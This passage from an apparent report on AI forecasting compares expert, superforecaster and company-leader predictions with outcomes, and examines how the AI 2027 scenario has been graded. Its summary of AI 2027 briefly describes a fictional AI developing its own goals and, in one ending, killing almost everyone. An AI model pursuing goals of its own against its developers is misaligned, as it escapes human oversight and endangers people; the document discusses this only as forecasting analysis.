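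The programming result deserves less weight than the table suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the latest set of problems soon after the survey closed. But as one reader pointed out, that set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and three between them. GPT-5.2 was clearly better, but only two or three problems separated an accurate forecast for 2026 from one that was four years too slow. Todd reports that the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025, which is harder to attribute to luck.

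Most forecasters expected generative AI to assist with 4% of work hours by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Some of that gap may come from the starting figure the survey gave respondents, which was 2% for November 2024. That figure came from an early draft of a study, and the midpoint of the later draft's range was 4.1%.

It is also too early to turn these results into a single delay factor. Some of the panel's forecasts are still open, so the results so far have the bias towards early events that Lehmann described. One open forecast is Todd's median of $225 billion for revenue at the end of 2026, which he thinks may prove too high.

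In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel again how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters were the more sceptical group in 2022, but they now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than the experts do. The forecasters have probably already fixed part of the error behind their 2022 misses, so adjusting their current forecasts by the full size of those misses would overcorrect.

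In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. Together, these imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts' 75th percentile of 2065 likewise implies about a 60% chance by then, and interpolating between the two dates puts the overall 50% chance at about 2057.

### Halfway between two trends

Todd's forecasts were more aggressive than most but still too slow on benchmarks. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026. By the end of 2025, it had already scored 40% on FrontierMath and more than double his forecast on LiveCodeBench Pro. Of the five formal forecasts he reviewed, three still looked consistent with his intervals in October 2026, and the other two were much too slow.

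His main explanation is that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody could tell in early 2025 whether this would last. Many of his forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one. The faster trend continued, and he had also given too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again.

Over 21 months, METR's time horizon would grow eightfold if it doubled every seven months and 38-fold if it doubled every four. A forecaster who averages the two numbers of doublings would expect 17-fold growth, which will be wrong by a factor of about 2.2 whichever trend holds.

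Forecasting a figure between the two trends can still be reasonable. For someone who thinks the trends equally likely, any figure between them is a fair median, and one near the middle limits the worst error. But a single number doesn't show that the forecaster expects one of two quite different outcomes. An interval wide enough to include both would have shown this and contained the result. Such a miss is also not necessarily evidence of bias, because the same forecasts would have looked like hype if progress had returned to the old trend.

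This excuse was weaker by April 2026, when the faster trend had lasted almost two years. The longest 80% time horizon on record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one every seven months, so the experts' median matched the old trend instead of falling halfway between the old trend and the faster one. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours. Todd, who had by then corrected his earlier mistakes, predicted six hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

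The survey's timing was unlucky for the experts. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published its result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which raised the record from 1.5 hours to 3.1. Most of the growth predicted for the year therefore happened while the survey was still open.

### The dispute over the panel's scenarios

In the panel's first survey, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each description, at that date, as the best match for what had happened, so their answers were not direct forecasts of AI progress. Murphy and colleagues initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

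Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" would give the same answer as someone who thinks 30% is the most likely share but wouldn't be surprised by 5% or 80%. Similarly, a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point and, according to a note in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025), changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors defended the question itself, arguing that asking people to predict the panel's later verdict makes it possible to reward accuracy on a matter with no objective answer.

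Another objection was that the slow scenario isn't very slow. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Someone who expected less progress had no slower option to choose. The author replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

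Murphy and colleagues describe the slow scenario as a plateau near current levels, but its text includes several abilities that many people wouldn't have credited to AI in 2025. The 28% for the slow scenario therefore combines the views of people who expected AI to stall with those of people who expected steady improvement. The two groups can't be separated using the answers, which matters for anyone looking for expert support for the stagnation view.

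### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In the 2016 survey, the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. By 2022, the median forecast was 2037. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that included a harder target, solving a major open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that their median date was about 2054.

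In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers had predicted a wait of about 30 years. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, the wait was 21 months, a delay factor of roughly 0.06.

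The panel's experts came closer in 2025, but their question was easier because it also counted AI that "substantially" assists in a solution. The median expert gave that a 60% chance by 2040, 15 years away. Sarma and colleagues cite this question as an example of how widely experts disagree, since a quarter of them put the chance by that date at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who did predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

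Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. This was sensible, and many mathematicians would have agreed, but it led him to update his forecast for open problems too little as benchmark scores rose.

The researchers' answer of 2054 may have a simpler explanation. It is 30 years after the survey, as Platt's Law predicts, and a respondent with no particular view could easily have chosen it to mean "very hard, but not impossible". Multiplying such an answer by a correction factor won't turn it into a good forecast. Multiplying the lead times in the 2016 survey by 0.06 would have predicted that AI would fold laundry as well as the best humans within four months, but it still couldn't do that in 2023.

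## How predictions by AI company leaders turned out

In October 2026, Todd looked back over 18 months of AI progress and concluded that AI company leaders had expected slightly too much, although most forecasters had expected too little. His rule of thumb is that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, a delay factor of 1 to 3.

This range is wide enough that something predicted to take two years could take anywhere from two to six. The upper end may partly reflect how short the record is, since something predicted to take six months would not show up within 18 months if it took more than three times as long as predicted.

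### Nine predictions

The table lists well-known dated predictions by company leaders and, in one case, by a company. The three that Amodei made on 10 March 2025 come from the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), and Fortune (2026) reported the one from January 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, paraphrases the predictions by Elon Musk and Altman.

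| Who and when | Prediction | Date named | Outcome by early December 2026 | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Hasn't happened | At least 1.5 |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Roughly true in software, unclear elsewhere | About 1 in software |
| Hassabis, early 2025 | AGI in three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | Open | Not yet due |
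| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Late | About 1.6 to more than 3 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Disputed, even for Anthropic's own code | 0.9 to more than 1.2 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners" in many fields | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open | Not yet due |
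| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open | Not yet due |
| Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, autumn 2025 | Automated AI research | March 2028 | Open | Not yet due |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most or all software engineering from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open | Not yet due |

Only four of the nine predictions have come due, and two of those came from a single answer Amodei gave on stage. Their delay factors are consistent with Todd's range, but four cases are too few to establish it.

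How Altman's prediction is graded depends on how much work agents must do to count as having joined the workforce. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reported that the company's engineers were completing 67% more code changes a day as they used its coding agent more. That supports a delay factor of about 1 for software companies, but it isn't evidence about accountants.

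The delay factor also depends on which quotation is used. Wiblin recalls Hassabis saying in early 2025 that AGI was three to five years away, while AI Forecast Ledger lists him as expecting it in five to ten years. If AGI took seven years, the delay factor would be 1.4 to 2.3 for the first version and 0.7 to 1.4 for the second.

### Whose code?

Amodei said that AI would write 90% of "the code" but didn't say whose code he meant. Most retellings leave out his qualification that programmers would still have to decide what to build and judge whether a design was secure.

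In autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research checked the claim, assuming that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. According to his *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged, meaning code added to a codebase that colleagues use or that the company might deploy. On a minority of teams, the share was around 90%. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code is counted, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

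Amodei judged his prediction more favorably. In September 2025 he put the share at "70, 80, 90%". In October he told Marc Benioff, the CEO of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Greenblatt objects less to the original optimism than to the failure to correct the record clearly.

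By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and because humans didn't type all of the remaining lines. Its leaders estimate 90% or more when they include scripts and experiments. These figures come from the company that made the prediction, but they are more precise than a remark on stage, and Anthropic explains what the 80% figure counts.

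The best argument that the prediction came true for all code in the world is Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). Published a year after the original reports, *Claim Chowder* suggests that AI may well have been generating at least 90% of new lines by then. People might have been writing about as much code as before, but AI was also producing apps and libraries that nobody would otherwise have written.

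Figures from GitHub, where most of the world's software developers store their code, make this plausible. Anthropic reports that GitHub received about one billion commits, or saved changes, in 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. The 2025 average was about 19 million a week. If people still made 19 million a week and AI made the rest, AI made 93% of commits in mid-2026. This estimate is rough because commits vary in size and other kinds of automation also make them.

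Other evidence suggests that AI was not writing 90% of the world's code by the September deadline. Amplifying cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote 4% of public commits on GitHub. This is far below 90%, though it covers only one tool. A separate Anthropic report found that the share of GitHub projects with any coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, so it must have been below half at that point.

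The next table follows Greenblatt in treating "three to six months" as a median of 4.5 months.

| Whose code | Evidence | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, including scripts and experiments | Nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025; 90% or more by mid-2026 | 1.6 to 3.3 |
| Anthropic's merged code | About 50% in October 2025; more than 80% in May 2026 | About 3 or more |
| The software industry's | Amodei claimed "most of the code at major AI companies" in June 2026 | Probably more than 3 |
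| The world's | Possibly 90% between March and mid-2026 | 2.7 to 3.3, if it has happened |

The industry row relies on Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Fifteen months after predicting 90%, he claimed "most", and only for AI companies. Other software firms were presumably further behind.

The prediction missed its deadline under every reading in the table, although by the broadest count of Anthropic's code it may have come close. The readings differ mainly in how late it was. Most of the delay factors are near or above the top of Todd's range, so the prediction fits his rule less well than its reputation as a near miss suggests.

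Amodei's bolder prediction, that AI might be writing essentially all code within 12 months, may have done better. Ten months later, Fortune quoted Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, as saying that the share of code written by AI across Anthropic was "pretty much 100%". Cherny had also posted on X that he no longer made even small edits by hand. The company's measured share of merged code was lower four months after the Fortune quote, so Cherny was probably speaking loosely or counting differently.

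These percentages don't measure how much more useful work gets done. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had written as much code as before and AI had added the rest, AI's share would be 87.5% even though it replaced no human-written code. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the 90% claim "False in the relevant sense" on the grounds that the number of lines is the wrong thing to count.

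### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's most important prediction is that "powerful AI" will arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, so the deadline is a few months away. Amodei uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do on a computer, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Some of this has arrived, since AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics, but the rest is much harder to judge.

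It isn't clear how confident Anthropic was in its prediction. In March 2025, it told the US government that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but its blog post about the submission said "we expect" them by then. That month, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Nobel-level models were two, three or maybe four years away, with 70% or 80% confidence. Greenblatt treated the company's prediction as a 50% chance.

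In the November 2025 analysis for Redwood Research, he turned the prediction into something that events could contradict sooner. The method has three stages.

1. **Define the milestone.** Powerful AI should be able to automate AI research almost completely, do nearly all the remote scientific work at a given company, and do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction is false.
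2. **Work backwards.** Greenblatt borrowed the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, where a system of this kind appears in September 2027. To get there by March, starting from a position about four months behind the scenario in October 2025, AI would have to cover 27 months of the story in 17. He therefore compressed the scenario to about 60% of its length and read off what should happen along the way.
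3. **Compare the steps with existing trends.** METR's time horizons pointed to 16-hour tasks at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026, far short of the automation the timeline required by then. Greenblatt concluded that the prediction had about a 6% chance of coming true.

The 6% also reflects expected delays after AI can do long coding tasks. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones, and beating a decent engineer is easier than beating the best. Making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because research also depends on computing power and other inputs. Greenblatt thought a breakthrough could still produce powerful AI on time, but he estimated that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend come about once a decade.

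Greenblatt partly accepts a good objection to this reasoning. AI systems could barely work as software agents 18 months earlier, so a trend fitted to the years before that might be a poor guide to the next 18 months. He widened his uncertainty because of this, but still didn't expect powerful AI by early 2027.

### The steps compared with events

Greenblatt's steps describe engineering work inside AI companies. He thought this work was harder than METR's test tasks, so he halved METR's time horizons to estimate the length of tasks AI could complete at those companies.

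| Date | Step needed for powerful AI in March 2027 | State of AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI completes most day-long tasks; engineers work 1.8 times as fast | Reached between about May and August |
| June 2026 | AI completes most two-week tasks; engineers work almost three times as fast | Task length not reached; speed disputed |
| September 2026 | AI completes most tasks that take many months; engineers work five times as fast | Not reached |
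| December 2026 | AI fully or almost fully automates research engineering | Not reached |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

The step predicted for March arrived late. In May, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, or at least eight after halving, which is about a working day. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers about twice as fast. Counting from October 2025, the step therefore took seven months (to May) to ten months (to August) instead of five, a delay factor of 1.4 to 2.

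The June step was much further off, because two weeks of work is about 80 hours, ten times the adjusted horizon for Mythos. Closing that gap takes 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at one doubling every four months. The true gap may be smaller, because 16 hours was about the longest horizon METR could measure.

Evidence on speed is less clear. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with Mythos as without AI. If that figure were accurate, AI would already have passed the speed required for June. But Anthropic thinks the true figure was lower, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

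Individual successes can also make AI look more advanced than it is. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. But these were separate repairs, so they don't show that AI can keep a single complicated plan on track, as a four-year project would require.

Greenblatt's own forecasts were too slow. He expected AI to reach roughly the March 2026 step in December 2026, but it got there by August at the latest. By mid-May, AI had reached both of his end-of-2026 trend figures on METR's tests, 16 hours at a 50% success rate and three hours at 80%. He also expected AI companies' annualised revenue to be about $100 billion in May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed that by July 2026.

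Others who followed the trend also underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from about five for the previous record-holder. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

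Progress was faster than Greenblatt had expected but slower than Anthropic's timeline required. He had said in advance that in this case he would move his own dates earlier and Anthropic should probably move its dates later. He had also said that if AI were on Anthropic's timeline in June 2026, he would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15%. AI was behind that timeline on task length, so by his reasoning the chance should have been lower than that.

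If the whole timeline from October 2025 takes 1.4 to 2 times as long as predicted, as the March step did, powerful AI would arrive between October 2027 and August 2028. Measured from March 2025, Anthropic's prediction would then have a delay factor of about 1.3 to 1.7, well within Todd's range. But this assumes that the later steps slip by the same proportion as the March step, and the June step already looks worse.

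Company leaders can also deliberately slow the progress they predicted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down because progress since the summer had been so fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is only about 6% of the time between March 2025 and March 2027, so it would explain little if a prediction came true much later than expected. A longer pause would make it difficult to tell whether a prediction was late because it was too optimistic or because the company chose to slow down.

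### Counting misses or measuring delays

Five of the 11 predictions on AI Forecast Ledger have a final grade, with one hit and four misses. The hit, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came from a bet by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, not from a company leader. Musk, Altman and Amodei each have one graded prediction, and all three were misses.

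The delay factors are about 1 for Altman (in software), 1.6 to more than 3 for Amodei, and at least 1.5 for Musk. Anyone planning for 2025 needed to know that all three would miss their deadlines, but for planning for 2027 it is more useful to know that AI was writing most of Anthropic's code within about a year.

The fourth miss shows another problem with the ledger. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The ledger counts this as a miss because the number of radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The number of radiologists is a fair test of Hinton's career advice, but it doesn't show whether AI could read scans better than a radiologist by 2021.

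Measuring delays can be too forgiving, because a scorer who wants to defend Amodei can choose the broadest definition of "code", find the earliest date when his prediction was true under that definition, and report a delay factor of 1.6. Both methods ignore how confident the forecaster was. Greenblatt interpreted Amodei as giving about a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of code within six months, and a calibrated forecaster who says 65% is wrong about a third of the time.

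### Always next year

No fixed delay factor works for someone who keeps predicting that the same thing is the same number of years away. In April 2019, Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none in 2020, and he kept predicting full self-driving within about a year. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) accuses him of doing the same with AGI, "moving AGI to next year, again" without consequences.

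Suppose someone predicts every January that an event is one year away, and it happens ten years after the first forecast. The first forecast has a delay factor of 10 and the last has a factor of 1. The average is 5.5, but multiplying each one-year forecast by 5.5 would give a date that is too early for the first five forecasts and too late for the last five.

When a forecast always puts an event one year away, adjusting it for past misses doesn't help. After three years, the event has already taken three times as long as first predicted, so a reader might multiply the next forecast by three. After nine years, the reader would multiply by nine, even though the event really is a year away by then. Because the forecast lead time never changes, it carries no information about the actual one. Such a forecast should get a weight of zero in the shrinkage formula from the section on discounting,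 so that the estimate comes entirely from the reference class.

A reader can spot this pattern by checking whether the predicted date moves a year later each year. Amodei's statements about powerful AI are harder to classify than Musk's. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he said it could be as little as one to two years away, though possibly much further. In June he wrote that it was likely if the trends behind AI progress lasted "only a year or two longer".

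The midpoint of Amodei's June 2026 range is December 2027. Anthropic's March 2025 prediction centred on about January 2027, so by that comparison the date slipped 11 months in 15, worryingly close to the 15 months it would have slipped if it had stayed equally far away. But Amodei's own March 2025 estimate of two to four years centred on March 2028, three months later than the midpoint of his June range.

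## How the AI 2027 scenario has been graded

Company leaders have made only a few dated predictions, and people still argue about what some of them meant. *AI 2027* is easier to check because it gives numbers for specific dates throughout the story. Its authors estimated that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August 2026 they raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. Both estimates depend a good deal on what they chose to count.

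### The story and its date

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on using AI to speed up AI research. Unreliable AI agents appear in mid-2025. By early 2026 AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without it, and in January 2027 a new model triples the speed. In the AI Futures Project's summary, the speed-up is fourfold once AI automates coding in early 2027 and 2,000-fold once superintelligence arrives at the end of the year. China steals a model, and OpenBrain's AI develops its own goals. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down and a small committee ends up controlling a superintelligence.

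The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the date was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in early 2024. That median had moved later by publication, and shifting the whole story to match would have taken a lot of work. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggests thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

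The authors therefore expected a pace below 100%. Kokotajlo's April 2025 median implied about 70% of the scenario's pace and Lifland's implied 36%, so a graded pace of 65% is close to Kokotajlo's forecast and much faster than Lifland's.

A story built from likely events also tends to leave out surprises. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, but over the scenario's 33 months it has a 63% chance of happening at least once. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few such events.

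### Four steps

The AI Futures Project describes its method as follows.

1. Write a detailed, concrete trajectory of how the future will go.
2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or heading somewhere else entirely. If they are roughly on track, estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario.
4. Make the rest of the forecast correspondingly faster or slower.

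The third step produces a meaningful pace only if reality is following roughly the same path as the scenario. The fourth step assumes that the pace so far will continue.

### The grades for 2025

The first grading came out in February 2026 and used evidence up to the end of 2025. SWE-bench Verified, the first item in the table, is a benchmark of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub.

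| Category | In the scenario | In reality | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | Two different published curves | Same measurements for both | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Well behind |
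| AI's speed-up of software research | Already noticeable in early 2025, then rising | Late 2025 about where the authors had put early 2025 | Far behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth, including much larger training runs | Growth as predicted, except perhaps in the largest run | Mostly on pace |

The SWE-bench score rose 2.5 points, about a fifth of the 13 points the scenario predicted. That fraction depends on the starting score. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), an outside assessment from July 2025, puts the best score when the scenario was published at about 65%, so reaching the same 74.5% would be almost half the predicted gain. Anthropic also reported higher scores for models that make many attempts in parallel and submit the best one. Those scores rose from 70.3% to 80.2%, two-thirds of the way to the 85% target.

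Other forecasters were also too optimistic about this benchmark. Respondents to a separate survey expected a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, but it was 81%.

The two time-horizon grades differ because of an error in the authors' original graph, whose curve didn't match their model. Horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown by that curve, and at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which AI automates coding in March 2027. The second comparison is a better test of the model, but anyone who relied on the graph in 2025 would have expected faster progress than happened.

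The forecast was also easier to match at the end of 2025 than it will be later, because the predicted curve gets steeper. The same kind of run reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The record in May was 3.1 hours. Reaching 120 hours by the end of December would take more than five doublings, one about every six weeks.

### A speed-up that nobody can observe

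The speed-up of AI research is the most important quantity in the scenario and the hardest to measure. After the scenario came out, METR published a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer on their tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. The AI 2027 team then decided they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the scenario. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for April.

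An invented example shows the effect on the grade. Suppose the forecasters originally thought AI made research 1.2 times as fast in April and predicted 1.4 times by December, but later conclude that the true figures were 1.05 and 1.23. The speed-up grew by 0.03 from the original April estimate, which is 15% of the predicted 0.2, but by 0.18 from the corrected estimate, which is 90%.

The February grading used the original starting point and gave this category a pace of 17%. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said this was "arguably" too harsh, since the speed-up did grow substantially during 2025. But the lower level of speed-up also matters, because it leaves AI further to go before it automates research. The simplest way to account for this is to add a fixed delay. If progress started about nine months behind the scenario and then matched its pace, the events of January 2027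 would arrive around October 2027. Stretching the whole timeline to fit a 17% pace would put them in 2035.

### One number from 15 predictions

Seven of the 15 predictions in the February grading were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors instead gave each category equal weight, which produced 58% to 66% depending on how they averaged, and they used about 65% as the headline figure.

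They chose this weighting because they are mainly uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and they can track capabilities directly. That reasoning is sensible, but the weighting counts a rough guess about research speed-up as much as all seven compute predictions together.

The next table shows when the events of the scenario's 2027, the year in which it goes from automated coding to superintelligence, would happen at different paces. The scenario was published on 3 April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before its end. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months become about 32, which moves the start to December 2027, and the 33 months become nearly 51, which moves the end to June 2029.

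| Pace | Source of the figure | The scenario's January 2027 | The scenario's December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average, February | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | Headline figure, February | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 70% | Low end, August | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions in February; Kokotajlo's working figure in August | August 2027 | November 2028 |
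| 84% | Median of single predictions, February | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | High end, August | March 2027 | April 2028 |

Using only the February evidence, the choice of weights moves superintelligence by 17 months, from July 2028 to December 2029.

Averaging paces also gives earlier dates than averaging delays. If one category moves at half the predicted pace and another at the full pace, the mean pace is 75%, which implies a delay factor of 1.33. Averaging the two delay factors, 2 and 1, gives 1.5 instead. Both averages are valid but measure different things, and the gap between them grows when one category is far behind the rest.

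### What changed during 2026

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) kept the 65% figure but reported that coding agents had improved faster than expected over the previous three to five months. Claude Code had reached more than $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by early February, nine months after its release. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

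In August, Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75%. If they had measured the same things both times, raising the average since April 2025 from 65% to 75% would have required progress at about 87% of the scenario's pace from January to mid-August.

But they had changed what they measured. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included one of the worst misses, and the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. They also began grading the research speed-up from public and internal AI separately. The rise from 65% therefore isn't a clean measurement of faster progress, though there are good reasons to retire old predictions, since a score from summer 2025 is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving a year later.

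Revenue did improve relative to the scenario, which has its leading company reach $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion by July, so the larger of the two had at least $50 billion. Valuations had grown at only 44% of the predicted pace in the February grading, but according to Lifland they caught up with the scenario during the spring.

The worst grade in August was for public attention to AI, which was measured by a survey that showed no increase. The authors suspect they chose a poor measure. One reader replied that the authors' impression of growing interest probably came from the kind of people they talk to, and Kokotajlo agreed that outsiders should trust the survey over that impression. He also passed on a better objection, which was that public attention doesn't make AI improve faster or slower, so it arguably shouldn't count towards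 the pace. Leaving it out would have made the pace higher.

The August update also used an earlier scenario date when converting the pace into a forecast. In the scenario, AI automates coding in March 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this becomes April 2028, and at 75%, November 2027. But Lifland and colleagues give mid-2027 for Automated Coder at 75% and early 2028 at 60%. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches Automated Coder around December 2026. The earlier date is defensible because Automated Coder is slightly less demanding than the scenario's March milestone, but using it brings the forecast forward by about four months even though the pace is unchanged.

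### Grading their own work

The authors graded their own forecast, which is an obvious objection to the grades. They chose which predictions to grade, how to weight them and, for research speed-up, the estimate of what had happened. The pace they reported was also low when their timelines had lengthened and higher after their timelines had shortened. The same evidence could explain both changes. The grades in turn affected a forecast, since Kokotajlo moved his August forecast one month earlier to account for the 75% pace.

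In the authors' defence, they published a spreadsheet of their predictions and outcomes. Their headline figure in February was also lower than the two figures they got by weighting every prediction equally. Outsiders had also tried to grade the scenario, with mixed results.

*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* looked at the scenario's two numerical benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One was a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, but the best score in July was 45.2%. The paper suggested that the two milestones might take twice as long as predicted, which would move self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029. A co-author of the scenario mostly agreed that the results should nudge people towards longer timelines, but explained that "mid-2025" meant the end of August.

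By October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found the predictions late by "weeks, not months". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 62% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, at the end of September, and another system reached 70% on 3 October. Readers pointed out that the corrected test differs slightly from the original, and that a month's delay is large for a five-month forecast.

The readers were right about the proportions. The lead time was almost five months, measured to the end of August. AI passed the OSWorld target after six months, so the delay factor was about 1.2 if the two versions of the test are comparable. On SWE-bench, AI still hadn't reached 85% after nine months, so the delay factor was at least 1.8, if the 81% at the end of 2025 is the right score to use. One product launch can change a grade this early from "twice as slow" to "a few weeks late", so neither outside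 assessment is strong evidence about 2027.

### Predictions that were easy to get right

The February grading found most of the qualitative predictions on pace, but some of these deserve little credit. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* criticises an earlier prediction tracker for giving the scenario "100% accuracy" based on predictions that were obvious, very general or already true in April 2025. The AI 2027 team concedes that its description of how companies write rules for a model's behaviour was already accurate before publication.

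Other claims are too vague to grade. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading noted that people can discover that a model isn't aligned, but can't confirm that it is, meaning that it reliably has the goals its developers intended. Another reader objected that the project had graded the bioweapon prediction as on track because companies had tightened their safeguards. Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for stronger protection, which is much weaker than showing that its model could help a terrorist build a weapon.

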